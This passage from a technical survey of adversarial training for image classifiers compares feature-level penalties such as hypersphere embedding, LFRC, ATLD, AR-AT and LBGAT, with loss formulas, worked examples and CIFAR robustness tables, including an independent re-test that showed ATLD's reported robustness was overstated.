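$$-\frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \log \frac{e^{s(a,p)/\tau}}{\sum_{b \ne a} e^{s(a,b)/\tau}}$$

where $P$ is the set of images with the anchor's label, $s$ is the cosine similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. Suppose the anchor is attacked cat A, the other images are the three clean ones, and $\tau$ is 0.1. The similarities are 0.6 to clean cat A, 0.96 to cat B and 0.8 to the dog, which gives a loss of 2.01. If the attack had no effect, the loss would be 1.13. It can't fall below $\log 2$, or 0.69, because the two positives compete for the same total.

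In 2021, Bui and colleagues proposed adversarial supervised contrastive learning, which applies this idea to clean and attacked images together. They found that using selected pairs, 42.8% of the positives and 6.3% of the negatives, gave a 1.4% improvement over using every pair. The method also includes the KL penalty from TRADES, so the fair baseline is the same network trained with that penalty but without the feature terms.

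The labels matter because contrastive learning without them treats every other image as a negative, so it would push attacked cat A away from cat B as well as from the dog. *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility* (2022) found networks trained this way considerably less robust than supervised ones, even with the same image augmentations and training schedules, and attributed this to smaller margins between classes. Ghofrani and colleagues found that adding labels to contrastive learning improved robustness.

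### Classifying by angle

The logit for class $j$ equals $\|w_j\|\,\|f\|\cos\theta_j$, where $w_j$ is the class's weight vector and $\theta_j$ is its angle to the features $f$. The length of $f$ multiplies all the logits equally, so it can't change the predicted label. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Boosting Adversarial Training with Hypersphere Embedding*, remove both lengths, which leaves $\cos\theta_j$ as the logit. During training, the label loss multiplies the cosines by a scale $s$ and subtracts a margin $m$ from the correct one:

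$$-\log \frac{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)}}{e^{s(\cos\theta_y - m)} + \sum_{j \ne y} e^{s\cos\theta_j}}$$

On CIFAR-10 they set $s$ to 15 and $m$ to 0.2. The margin requires the features to be closer in angle to their own class than a correct prediction needs. In the TRADES version, this loss applies to the clean image, and the penalty compares the clean and attacked predictions without the scale or the margin.

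Pang and colleagues give two main reasons why this should help. First, an ordinary attack uses part of each step to change the length of the features, which achieves nothing. When they attacked an undefended network with two PGD steps, removing the length from the attack's loss lowered accuracy from 50.37% to 33.75%. Second, ordinary training can keep lowering the loss on easy images by lengthening their features, which draws the weight updates away from difficult images. Once the lengths are fixed, well-learned images contribute less to the updates, and attacked images can have more influence.

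The next table gives results for a WRN-34-10. The feature attack works on internal features, and FAB is one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | Feature attack (%) | FAB (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 86.75 | 53.97 | 52.38 | 51.23 |
| + hypersphere embedding | 86.19 | 59.36 | 52.88 | 54.45 |
| TRADES | 84.62 | 56.48 | 55.09 | 53.58 |
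| + hypersphere embedding | 84.88 | 62.02 | 58.13 | 53.50 |

The gain over TRADES was 5.5 points under PGD but disappeared under FAB. The narrow range of the logits probably explains much of the difference. At test time the network uses unscaled cosines as logits, which lie between −1 and 1, so with ten classes no probability can exceed 45%. If the cosines are 0.8 for cat, 0.4 for dog and 0 for frog, an attack on the cross-entropy loss pushes towards dog only 1.5 times as strongly as towards frog. Multiplying the cosines by 15 first raises the ratio to about 400, so the attack concentrates on the nearest wrong class.

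Pang and colleagues ran such an adaptive attack themselves, using the training loss with its scale and margin. The network trained with standard adversarial training and hypersphere embedding kept 55.25% accuracy after 20 steps and 52.54% after 500. Its lead over the network without the embedding, which they had attacked with ordinary PGD, fell from 5.4 points to 1.3 at 20 steps and from 6.0 to 0.9 at 500.

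Their ablation fits the same explanation. Under ordinary PGD, normalising only the features raised accuracy by 0.5 points, and normalising only the weights made no difference. Normalising both raised it by 5.0 points, and only this combination confines the logits to between −1 and 1. Under the longest gradient-free SPSA attack (80 iterations), hypersphere embedding changed accuracy by between −1.3 and +0.3 points across three training methods.

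On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with hypersphere embedding kept 39.85% accuracy under 50-step PGD, compared with 31.39% without it. If that attack also used plain cosines, the result is even harder to trust, because with 1,000 classes no probability could exceed 0.73% and the attack would push almost equally towards every wrong class.

Under AutoAttack, standard adversarial training with hypersphere embedding reached 53.16% accuracy on a WRN-34-10 and 53.74% on a WRN-34-20. Pang and colleagues trained these networks with a stronger weight decay and did not run AutoAttack on a matching network without the embedding. *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Hypersphere Embedding and Angular-based Regularizations* (2023) adds two angular penalties to the method, arguing that existing training losses make no use of the angles.

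### Prototypes as classifier weights

Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, make each class's weight vector double as its centre in feature space. Each of these prototypes $c_j$ has a fixed length $\alpha$, and the logit is $z_j = c_j^\top f/\alpha$. Their method, Adv-DPNP, adds a squared distance to the label loss, with weight $\lambda$:

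$$-\log p_y + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,\|f - c_y\|^2$$

Expanding the square gives $\|f - c_y\|^2 = \|f\|^2 - 2\alpha z_y + \alpha^2$. The term therefore rewards a higher correct logit and penalises long feature vectors. This penalty stops the network from lowering its label loss just by scaling up its features.

A second term pushes each prototype away from the nearest other prototype, which directly increases the distance to the decision boundary. For an image whose features sit exactly on its prototype, the nearest boundary is halfway to the nearest other prototype. If the two prototypes are at right angles, that distance is $0.71\alpha$. Spreading ten prototypes evenly and as far apart as possible raises it to only $0.75\alpha$, and with 100 classes it stays at about $0.71\alpha$. The term can therefore help classes whose prototypes start close together, such as cats and dogs, but it adds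 little once all the prototypes are roughly at right angles.

A third term keeps predictions on clean and attacked images consistent, much as TRADES does. As with ADR, this term makes it harder to attribute the result to the geometry.

The main difference from earlier class-based methods is that clean images train both the features and the prototypes, whereas attacked images train only the features. Without this rule, the label loss on attacked cat A would pull the cat prototype towards $(0.6, 0.8)$, in the direction of the dog. Pang and colleagues had derived the same effect for ordinary classifier weights and argued that it makes those weights oscillate during training.

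Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues compared Adv-DPNP with leading adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In the abstract, they claim higher clean accuracy than these methods but only "competitive" robustness. In the introduction, however, they claim that Adv-DPNP consistently outperforms these methods on both measures.

### Similarities within a batch

Class-based losses treat all images of a class alike, although some cats look more like dogs than others do. Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Feature Relation Consistency for Adversarial Robustness*, instead take the similarities between clean images as the target for attacked ones. Their method, LFRC, averages each feature map over its positions, scales the resulting vector to length 1, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair of images in the batch. For the three images in the example, the clean matrix $M$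 and the attacked matrix $M'$ are

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad M' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.96 & 0.8 \\ 0.96 & 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The rows and columns stand for cat A, cat B and the dog. With $B$ images in the batch, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LFRC}} = \frac{1}{B^2} \sum_{i,j} e^{|M'_{ij} - M_{ij}|}$$

The similarity between cat A and the dog changes by 0.8, the one between the cats by 0.16, and the one between cat B and the dog not at all. Each change appears twice in the matrix, so the loss is

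$$\frac{3 + 2\,(e^{0.8} + e^{0.16} + e^0)}{9} \approx 1.31$$

The minimum is 1. The exponential makes the gradient 1.9 times as large for the larger change as for the smaller one, whereas plain absolute differences would give both the same gradient. Unlike a triplet loss, LFRC also penalises any increase in similarity that the attack causes between the two cats.

An image's features can change even when the two matrices match. If an attack swapped the two features of every image, cat A would move to $(0, 1)$, cat B to $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the dog to $(1, 0)$. All the similarities would stay the same and the LFRC loss would be at its minimum, although cat A and the dog would have exchanged features. TRADES would penalise the resulting change in the predictions. LFRC relies on the training loss it accompanies to prevent such a swap.

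Liu, Kuang and colleagues add LFRC with a weight of 100 to three existing training losses. The table gives AutoAttack results for two of them.

| Dataset and network | Training | Clean, without → with LFRC (%) | AutoAttack, without → with LFRC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Standard | 83.30 → 82.44 | 46.77 → 47.55 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 81.86 → 82.43 | 48.30 → 49.39 |
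| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | Standard | 86.31 → 85.46 | 48.87 → 49.46 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 83.98 → 84.45 | 51.60 → 51.75 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Standard | 57.05 → 55.71 | 22.39 → 23.65 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | TRADES | 54.02 → 55.85 | 23.10 → 24.55 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | Standard | 60.67 → 59.12 | 24.24 → 24.96 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | TRADES | 57.27 → 56.27 | 26.78 → 27.38 |

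Robust accuracy rose in every row, by 0.15 to 1.45 points. The gains were larger on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10 and smaller in the wider network. Clean accuracy also rose in three of the four comparisons with TRADES, so those gains aren't equivalent to increasing $\beta$.

The layer and the form of the loss mattered as much as the constraint itself. Under AutoAttack, a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training reached 46.77% accuracy without LFRC and 47.55% with LFRC on the last of its four blocks. With LFRC on any of the first three blocks, accuracy fell to between 45.91% and 46.52%. Under PGD, however, LFRC appeared to help on the second and third blocks. Replacing the exponential in the loss with absolute differences gave 46.63% under AutoAttack, slightly below the baseline.

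Preserving the similarities is only loosely related to preserving accuracy. Across batches of CIFAR-10 images, the correlation between the change in the similarity matrix and the drop in accuracy was 0.49 for standard adversarial training and 0.37 for TRADES. The change in the matrix thus accounted for 24% and 13% of the variation in the accuracy drop.

Liu, Kuang and colleagues also tried LFRC with ordinary training and measured 50.12% accuracy under PGD, slightly higher than with standard adversarial training. They don't report AutoAttack accuracy for this network. That result would matter more here than for the other networks, because adversarial logit pairing without adversarial label training also looked robust until stronger attacks broke it.

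### The Gram matrix and an error bound

A Gram matrix contains the dot products of all pairs of vectors in a set. For vectors of length 1, it is the cosine-similarity matrix above. In *Improving Robust Generalization with Diverging Spanned Latent Space*, Dou, Gao and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical reason for keeping the Gram matrix stable under attack. They study robust generalisation, meaning accuracy on attacked images outside the training set, and find that penalising the difference between the clean and attacked Gram matrices leads to a tighter upper bound on the error for such images.

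They also show that methods which raise similarity within classes and lower it between them approximately minimise the same difference. This is plausible for an idealised batch in which clean images of the same class have identical features and the features of different classes are at right angles. The clean Gram matrix would then contain only ones and zeros, so matching it would mean pulling each class together and pushing the classes apart, as a triplet or contrastive loss does. In a real batch, matching the clean matrix can conflict with a class-based loss. When the attack raises the similarity of the two cats from 0.8 to 0.96, the class-based loss falls but the Gram matrix difference grows.

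A batch of 128 images has 8,128 pairs, and optimising the whole matrix takes a lot of computation. Dou and colleagues' algorithm, Subspace Diverging, uses volumes instead. Two vectors of length 1 with similarity $s$ span a parallelogram of area $\sqrt{1 - s^2}$. The attack reduces this area from 1 to 0.6 for cat A and the dog, and from 0.6 to 0.28 for the two cats. The algorithm increases the difference between the volume that all the attacked features span together and the volumes of the subspaces within it. If each subspace belongs to one class, this keeps each class compact and spreads the classes in different directions.

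Dou and colleagues report that the method improves advanced forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny ImageNet. The bound supports the choice of penalty, but lowering an upper bound on the error doesn't guarantee that the error falls.

### A discriminator for clean and attacked features

Two of Dou's co-authors, Shufei Zhang and Kaizhu Huang, had earlier worked on a constraint that covers the whole dataset. In *Improving Model Robustness with Latent Distribution Locally and Globally*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2021) agree with Zhang and Wang that label-based attacks distort the structure of the data, but object that feature scattering considers only one batch at a time. Their method, adversarial training with latent distribution (ATLD), continually trains a second network, the discriminator, to tell clean features from attacked ones.

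The discriminator outputs $A(f)$, the estimated probability that the features $f$ come from an attacked image. In the standard form of this objective, it maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log A(f(x')) + \log\big(1 - A(f(x))\big)\big]$$

With a perfect discriminator, this objective would equal twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the clean and attacked feature distributions, minus $2\log 2$. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. If the two distributions were identical, the discriminator would always output 1/2, and the objective would be −1.39. If they didn't overlap at all, the objective would be zero, however far apart they were.

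The training attack doesn't use labels. It moves each image by one step of size $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises $A(f(x'))$. The classifier then learns to label the attacked images correctly and to make their features indistinguishable from those of clean images. Standard adversarial training has neither the discriminator nor the label-free attack, and TRADES compares predictions image by image. The label smoothing is 0.5, as in feature scattering.

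Comparing distributions has the same weakness as comparing batches, because the discriminator could fail to detect a swap between the features of cats and dogs. Qian and colleagues also worried that a discriminator may detect differences in only some of the class clusters. They therefore train it to predict the class as well.

ATLD has a separate test-time component, which the paper calls inference with manifold transformation. Before classifying an image, it takes one step in the opposite direction:

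$$x_{\text{new}} = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log A(f(x))\big)$$

The test-time step is supposed to move an attacked image back among the clean ones. In the paper, ATLD− is the trained network alone, ATLD adds this step, and ATLD+ halves the step when the discriminator's confidence is low.

| CIFAR-10, PGD and CW tests | Test-time step | Clean (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW-100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
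| Feature scattering | None | 90.00 | 70.50 | 60.60 |
| ATLD | Full | 86.42 | 79.48 | 75.20 |
| ATLD+ | Limited | 90.78 | 79.82 | 74.46 |

Qian and colleagues also report AutoAttack accuracies of 70.49% for ATLD and 70.60% for ATLD+, both with the test-time step. These would be extraordinary for networks trained without extra data, since TRADES reached 53.08%.

The ATLD paper's own tables contain warning signs. Attacks made on a separate, adversarially trained ResNet-18 lowered ATLD's accuracy to 76.34%, while a direct attack with full access to the network, which should be stronger, lowered it only to 79.48%. On SVHN, ATLD was more accurate under FGSM (89.07%) than on clean images (85.85%).

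### The re-test of ATLD

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) tested the released networks. They first attacked ATLD− with self-adjusting PGD, using cross-entropy and the targeted logit-ratio loss. This reduced its accuracy to 7.7%, compared with 65.40% under 100-step CW. The training-time part of ATLD therefore left the network far less robust than feature scattering did, which kept 36.64% accuracy under AutoAttack.

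They then attacked ATLD+ with the test-time step in place. The original evaluation had made adversarial examples on other networks, without the step, and transferred them to the full defence. But the step is a single differentiable operation, so an attacker can compute gradients through it. Attacking this way with 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 12.6%, compared with the 65.07% reported in the version of the paper available at the time.

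The test-time step thus added about 5 points to a network with almost no robustness. Croce and colleagues found that inference took four times as long as usual, whereas Qian and colleagues had described the overhead as negligible. Qian and colleagues had also tried adaptive attacks that raised the classifier's and the discriminator's losses together, but accuracy under these attacks was still about 80%. Attacks on both losses are evidently too weak if they ignore how the test-time step changes the image.

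In the same study, Croce and colleagues point out that transferring AutoAttack examples between networks can be misleading. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails to fool the network it is attacking. If that network is robust, most of the transferred images are clean, and a defence will classify many of them correctly.

### How large the gains are

The triplet loss has the best-supported gain, because Croce and Hein tested it independently and it shares its architecture and settings with the baseline. But the 3.4-point gain is over a network from 2018, and standard adversarial training has improved since then. In Croce and Hein's tests, a network that used standard adversarial training with early stopping reached 53.42% accuracy under AutoAttack and 85.34% clean accuracy. It was 6 points more robust than the triplet network, although part of the difference may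 come from network size, and was within 0.3 points of the larger hypersphere network.

Early stopping matters in the LFRC results too. Liu, Kuang and colleagues report results for both the best and the last network of each training run. For a ResNet-18 with standard adversarial training, choosing the best network instead of the last raised AutoAttack accuracy from 44.11% to 46.77%, more than three times the gain from LFRC. They chose the best network by its PGD accuracy on the test images, which somewhat inflates all the figures. Adversarial weight perturbation added 2.4 points to the same baseline, and LFRC added another 1.1.

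Gains of about one point are also close to the variation between training runs. The LFRC tables don't report this variation, but the standard deviation for AR-AT was 0.47 points. A small real benefit is likely because the gains are consistent across datasets and networks. Its size in a strong network is uncertain, since the gain over TRADES on CIFAR-10 fell from 1.09 points in the ResNet-18 to 0.15 in the WRN-28-10.

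## Keeping clean accuracy: one-sided penalties, separate normalisation and teachers

The constraints described so far are designed mainly to improve robust accuracy, but the credible gains are small. AR-AT is designed to recover the clean accuracy that adversarial training loses. Waseda and colleagues attribute this loss to the usual penalty, which moves the clean features as well as the attacked ones, and to normalisation layers that process clean and attacked images together. Other methods avoid both problems by taking their target from a second network trained on ordinary images.

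### Which features should move?

Write $f$ and $f'$ for the clean and attacked features, $D$ for the distance between them and $\mathrm{sg}$ for stop-gradient, which treats its argument as a constant during training. Waseda and colleagues split the symmetric penalty in two:

$$D(f', f) = \tfrac12\, D\big(f', \mathrm{sg}(f)\big) + \tfrac12\, D\big(\mathrm{sg}(f'), f\big)$$

Minimising the first part moves the attacked features towards the clean ones. Minimising the second moves the clean features towards the attacked ones, which the attack has already pushed towards a wrong class. (The two sides have the same value, but the right side has half the gradient. The weight of the penalty can make up for that.)

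The second part may work against the label loss. Two losses are in gradient conflict when the dot product of their gradients is negative, so that a small step that lowers one raises the other. A network with two inputs and one output, $f = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, is enough to show how this happens. Suppose both weights are 1 and the output should be high for the correct class. The clean input is $(1, 0)$, and the attack lowers the second number by 0.1, so the output falls from 1 to 0.9. The label loss on the clean input wants a higher output, so its gradient on the weights points along $(-1, 0)$. With half the squared difference as the penalty, the gradients are:

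| Output that the penalty moves | Gradient on the weights | Cosine with the label loss's gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked only | $(-0.1,\ 0.01)$ | 0.995 |
| Clean only | $(0.1,\ 0)$ | −1 |
| Both | $(0,\ 0.01)$ | 0 |

Lowering the clean output to match the attacked one reduces the first weight, the only one that helps classify the clean input. When the penalty moves both outputs, their effects on the first weight cancel, and training reduces only the weight on the input the attacker used.

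Waseda and colleagues found the same pattern in a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. With the naive symmetric penalty, the cosine between the gradients of the penalty and the label losses was around zero, and the two gradients conflicted in more than 40% of the parameters. Larger batches didn't help. Penalising only the clean side produced strong conflict, while penalising only the attacked side removed most of the conflict and raised the average cosine from 0.06 to 0.68.

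A high cosine isn't necessarily a good sign, though. In the two-input example, equal steps on the symmetric and attacked-only penalties shrink the gap between the outputs by the same amount. The attacked-only penalty aligns with the label loss because it also raises the first weight, which the label loss would have done anyway. *ExGrad* (2026) uses a more direct measure than the angle between gradients. It tests how three candidate updates change the current margin on attacked images and combines their gradients based on the results.

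### Why stop-gradient alone isn't enough

The next table shows how accuracy changed when Waseda and colleagues added stop-gradient and separate normalisation layers to the naive penalty. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then AutoAttack accuracy, in per cent. The penalty acts only on the last layer's features.

| Training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 |
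|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive penalty | 82.93 / 46.50 | 86.25 / 41.17 | 60.23 / 19.66 | 61.70 / 20.72 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47 / 45.21 | 86.60 / 42.04 | 61.55 / 20.15 | 61.82 / 19.76 |
| Separate normalisation | 84.35 / 47.96 | 87.13 / 47.31 | 62.41 / 22.45 | 62.72 / 24.32 |
| Both | 85.51 / 49.30 | 88.27 / 47.98 | 67.04 / 22.25 | 67.87 / 24.46 |

In the first column, stop-gradient alone gave the highest gradient cosine of the four versions but lowered both accuracies. Separate normalisation alone left the cosine at 0.14 and still improved both accuracies. So removing gradient conflict can't be the whole remedy.

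Waseda and colleagues' explanation depends on how batch normalisation works. A batch normalisation layer subtracts a mean from each feature and divides by a standard deviation, then multiplies by a learned scale and adds a learned offset. During training it computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch, and at test time it uses running averages. If a feature averages 2 on clean images and 4 on attacked ones, a shared layer subtracts about 3 from both, so neither group is centred on zero. *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (2019) therefore proposed separate layers for clean and attacked images.

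Stop-gradient makes the mismatch worse because it removes the pull on the clean features, which had helped hold clean and attacked features together. The measured distance between the two groups grew. Separate layers can accommodate the larger distance. Once they are in place, stop-gradient adds 1.1 to 1.2 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and about 5 points on CIFAR-100. It adds much less to robust accuracy, where most of the gain came with the separate layers.

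### What the separate layers do

There is good reason to doubt the mixed-averages explanation. A separate normalisation layer could help through its mean and standard deviation or through its learned scale and offset. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested each pair separately in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on clean and attacked images and no penalty linking the two. All but the first row use the attacked-image settings at test time.

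| Separate for clean and attacked images | Clean (%) | PGD-10 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| Mean and standard deviation | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 |
| Scale and offset | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 |
| All four | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |

The fully shared network appears robust under PGD, but its accuracy collapses under AutoAttack, which is a typical case of gradient masking. Separating either the scale and offset or the mean and standard deviation prevents most of the collapse at this budget. The two options differ more clearly at a budget of 16/255, where AutoAttack accuracy was 23.43% with a separate scale and offset and 10.64% with a separate mean and standard deviation.

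Zhang and colleagues also found that clean and attacked images have almost the same means and standard deviations when the network processes them with the same scale and offset. Earlier work reported a large gap because it compared layers with different learned parameters. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network needs a few separate weights for each of its two tasks, classifying clean images and resisting attacks.

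A penalty that links the clean and adversarial tasks also works. At 16/255, adding a KL penalty between the clean and attacked predictions raised the shared network's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly above that of the network with separate layers. The resulting loss is close to TRADES. The naive network of Waseda and colleagues probably kept 46.50% accuracy with shared layers because its feature penalty also links clean and attacked images.

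In a trained AR-AT network, the choice of normalisation layers alone determines whether the network is robust. With the layers for attacked images, the ResNet-18 has 87.93% clean accuracy and 52.13% under 20-step PGD. With the layers for clean images and all other weights unchanged, it has 92.84% and 1.98%. We can't choose the right set for each image because, as *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* (2022) points out, we don't know at test time whether an image is clean or attacked. AR-AT therefore uses the attacked-image layers for every image and gives up 4.9 points of clean accuracy.

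### The full method and the choice of layers

With one penalised layer, the complete AR-AT loss is

$$a\,L\big(h(x'), y\big) + (1-a)\,L\big(h_c(x), y\big) + \gamma\, D\big(q(f'),\, \mathrm{sg}(f_c)\big)$$

Here $h_c$ is the same network with the clean-image normalisation layers, $f_c$ is its features, and $D$ is the cosine distance. The weight $a$ is the clean accuracy of $h_c$ on the training set in the previous epoch. At 90% accuracy, the label loss has weight 0.9 on the attacked image and 0.1 on the clean image. On the WRN-34-10, this rule gave 52.72% accuracy under 20-step PGD, while the best of five fixed settings gave 50.35%. On the ResNet-18, the best fixed setting did as well as the rule.

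The predictor $q$ is a small network of two linear layers with a narrow middle. The attacked features don't have to equal the clean ones, as long as $q$ can predict the clean ones from them. Waseda and colleagues added it because attacks keep changing as the weights change, and found that it made training steadier. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy from 85.51% to 86.29% in one table and 87.23% in another, and left AutoAttack accuracy at 49.30%. On CIFAR-100, it added 0.6 points of clean accuracy and 0.2 of robust accuracy.

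AR-AT can also penalise several layers at once, each with its own predictor. This table gives clean accuracy and accuracy under 20-step PGD on CIFAR-10.

| Penalised layers | ResNet-18 (%) | WRN-34-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 86.28 / 51.78 | 88.87 / 52.50 |
| Last two stages | 87.35 / 52.27 | 88.95 / 50.74 |
| Every block in the last stage | 87.16 / 52.27 | 89.50 / 51.76 |
| Every activation in the last stage | 87.93 / 52.13 | 90.81 / 52.72 |

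Penalising every activation in the last stage raised clean accuracy by 1.7 to 1.9 points compared with penalising only the penultimate layer, without reducing robustness. Extending the penalty to the previous stage lowered the wider network's robust accuracy by 1.8 points. LFRC, which preserves similarities within a batch, also improved accuracy under AutoAttack only when it acted on the last block. These results are the best evidence on where to put a feature penalty, and they favour late layers, preferably several of them. The evidence comes from residual networks on small images, and Waseda and colleagues list the choice of layer in new architectures as an open problem.

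### Comparison with TRADES

The table below compares the full method with TRADES, again listing clean accuracy first and AutoAttack accuracy second. The results in the last column use network weights averaged over part of training. The TRADES runs didn't use averaging.

| Dataset and network | TRADES (%) | AR-AT (%) | AR-AT, averaged weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 81.25 / 48.54 | 87.82 / 49.02 | 86.44 / 50.28 |
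| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 84.33 / 51.75 | 90.89 / 50.77 | 90.06 / 54.03 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 54.74 / 23.60 | 67.51 / 23.38 | 67.17 / 24.36 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 57.61 / 26.88 | 72.51 / 24.18 | 72.37 / 27.31 |

Without averaging, almost all of AR-AT's gain is in clean accuracy, which rose by 6.6 points on both CIFAR-10 networks and by 13 to 15 points on CIFAR-100. Robust accuracy rose by half a point in the first row and fell in the other three. Averaging added 3.3 points of robust accuracy to the wide network on CIFAR-10, but this benefit isn't specific to AR-AT, since NuAT2, an unrelated method in the same comparison, gained 3.5 points from averaging.

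TRADES can also reach higher clean accuracy with a smaller $\beta$, but AR-AT achieves a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, measured 88.64% clean accuracy and 48.11% accuracy under AutoAttack for a WRN-34-10 trained by TRADES with $\beta = 1$. AR-AT is more than two percentage points better on both.

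AR-AT's advantage is smaller against a stronger baseline. Waseda and colleagues combined TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and trained it with smaller perturbation budgets to favour clean accuracy. At a training budget of 5/255, it reached 87.76% clean accuracy and 52.63% under AutoAttack. AR-AT trained at 9/255 reached 89.83% and 52.60%. At almost equal robustness, AR-AT is about 2 points ahead on clean images, compared with 6.6 in the table.

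AR-AT also adds less training time than TRADES, with each step taking 15% longer than in standard adversarial training, compared with 51% longer for TRADES. On Imagenette, a set of ten easy ImageNet classes at a higher resolution, AR-AT reached 88.66% clean accuracy and 59.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 79.21% and 53.98% for TRADES.

The training budget doesn't have to be the same for every image. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images that the network classifies correctly but that an attack with a tenth of the usual budget can get misclassified. Weakening the training attack on these images barely changed the robustness of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and, with a suitable perturbation size, improved clean accuracy. Weakening it on all the other images greatly reduced robustness. Some of the clean accuracy lost in adversarial training apparently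 does nothing to improve robustness.

### The same changes made to TRADES

Stop-gradient and separate normalisation can be used without a feature penalty, and Waseda and colleagues also applied them to the TRADES penalty. The result, asymmetric TRADES, has label losses on both images. It is the KL version in the earlier comparison of feature and prediction penalties, and that comparison is still the most direct one available. The table also shows the results of leaving out either change, again for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

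| Training | Clean (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 81.25 | 48.54 |
| Asymmetric TRADES | 85.62 | 48.58 |
| Asymmetric TRADES without stop-gradient | 82.13 | 48.97 |
| Asymmetric TRADES without separate normalisation | 80.90 | 49.93 |
| Cosine penalty on the last features, both changes | 85.51 | 49.30 |

The changes raised the clean accuracy of TRADES by 4.4 points without any penalty on features, out of the 6.6 points by which AR-AT leads it. The remaining 2.2 points came with the predictor, the extra layers and the automatic weighting. The predictor and the extra layers do depend on penalising features, because a TRADES penalty can act on only one layer and Waseda and colleagues thought a narrow predictor made no sense for logits.

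The last change in the ablation doesn't fit their account very well. With the feature penalty, separate normalisation raised both clean and robust accuracy. With the KL penalty, it raised clean accuracy by 4.7 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.4, so in this case it seems to trade some robustness for clean accuracy.

### Logits from a teacher

LBGAT, the method of Cui and colleagues, trains two networks side by side. One learns to label clean images. The other receives only attacked images, and learns to reproduce the first network's logits for the clean copies. With $z_r$ and $z_c$ for the logits of the robust and clean networks, and $p_c$ for the clean network's probabilities, the loss is

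$$\|z_r(x') - z_c(x)\|^2 \;-\; \log p_{c,y}(x)$$

apart from a constant factor on the squared error. The robust network has no label loss of its own, and giving it one lowered its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 57.55% to 55.50%. Cui and colleagues argue that a clean network's logits contain useful information about which classes resemble each other. Mistaking a dog for a cat is forgivable, but an adversarially trained network may confidently call it a truck.

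| Training, WRN-34-10 | CIFAR-10, clean / AutoAttack (%) | CIFAR-100, clean / AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES, $\beta = 1$ | 88.64 / 48.11 | 62.37 / 22.24 |
| TRADES, $\beta = 6$ | 84.92 / 52.64 | 56.50 / 26.87 |
| LBGAT | 88.22 / 52.86 | 70.03 / 27.05 |
| LBGAT plus a TRADES penalty of weight 6 | 81.98 / 53.14 | 60.43 / 29.34 |

LBGAT matched the robustness of TRADES at $\beta = 6$, with clean accuracy 3.3 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 13.5 points higher on CIFAR-100. Adding the TRADES penalty to LBGAT removed most of this gain.

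Waseda and colleagues think LBGAT works because using two networks has the same effect as these two remedies. Each network has its own normalisation layers, and the robust network's clean features are not pulled towards its attacked ones. But LBGAT has no stop-gradient, so its squared error also trains the clean network. This may explain why the two papers disagree about sharing weights. When Cui and colleagues made the networks share everything except their normalisation layers, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell to 64.89% on clean images and 24.02% under AutoAttack, whereas AR-AT did better with shared weights than with separate ones. In the shared version of LBGAT, the pull on the clean logits also changes the robust network's weights, and AR-AT blocks this pull.

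### Features from a teacher

*Adversarial Finetuning with Latent Representation Constraint to Mitigate Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff* (Suzuki, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2023) presents ARREST, which first trains a network on clean images and keeps a frozen copy as the teacher. It then fine-tunes the network on attacked images for 20 epochs, with a penalty on the angle between the network's penultimate-layer features for the attacked images and the teacher's for the clean ones.

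A further component, noisy replay, measures the angle between the network's clean features and the teacher's. If the angle for an image exceeds a threshold, usually 30 degrees, training replaces the attack on that image with random noise. Using the clean image instead of noise kept clean accuracy high but did not improve robustness during fine-tuning.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18, clean / AutoAttack (%) | WRN-34-10, clean / AutoAttack (%) |
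|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 84.71 / 44.19 | 87.14 / 44.04 |
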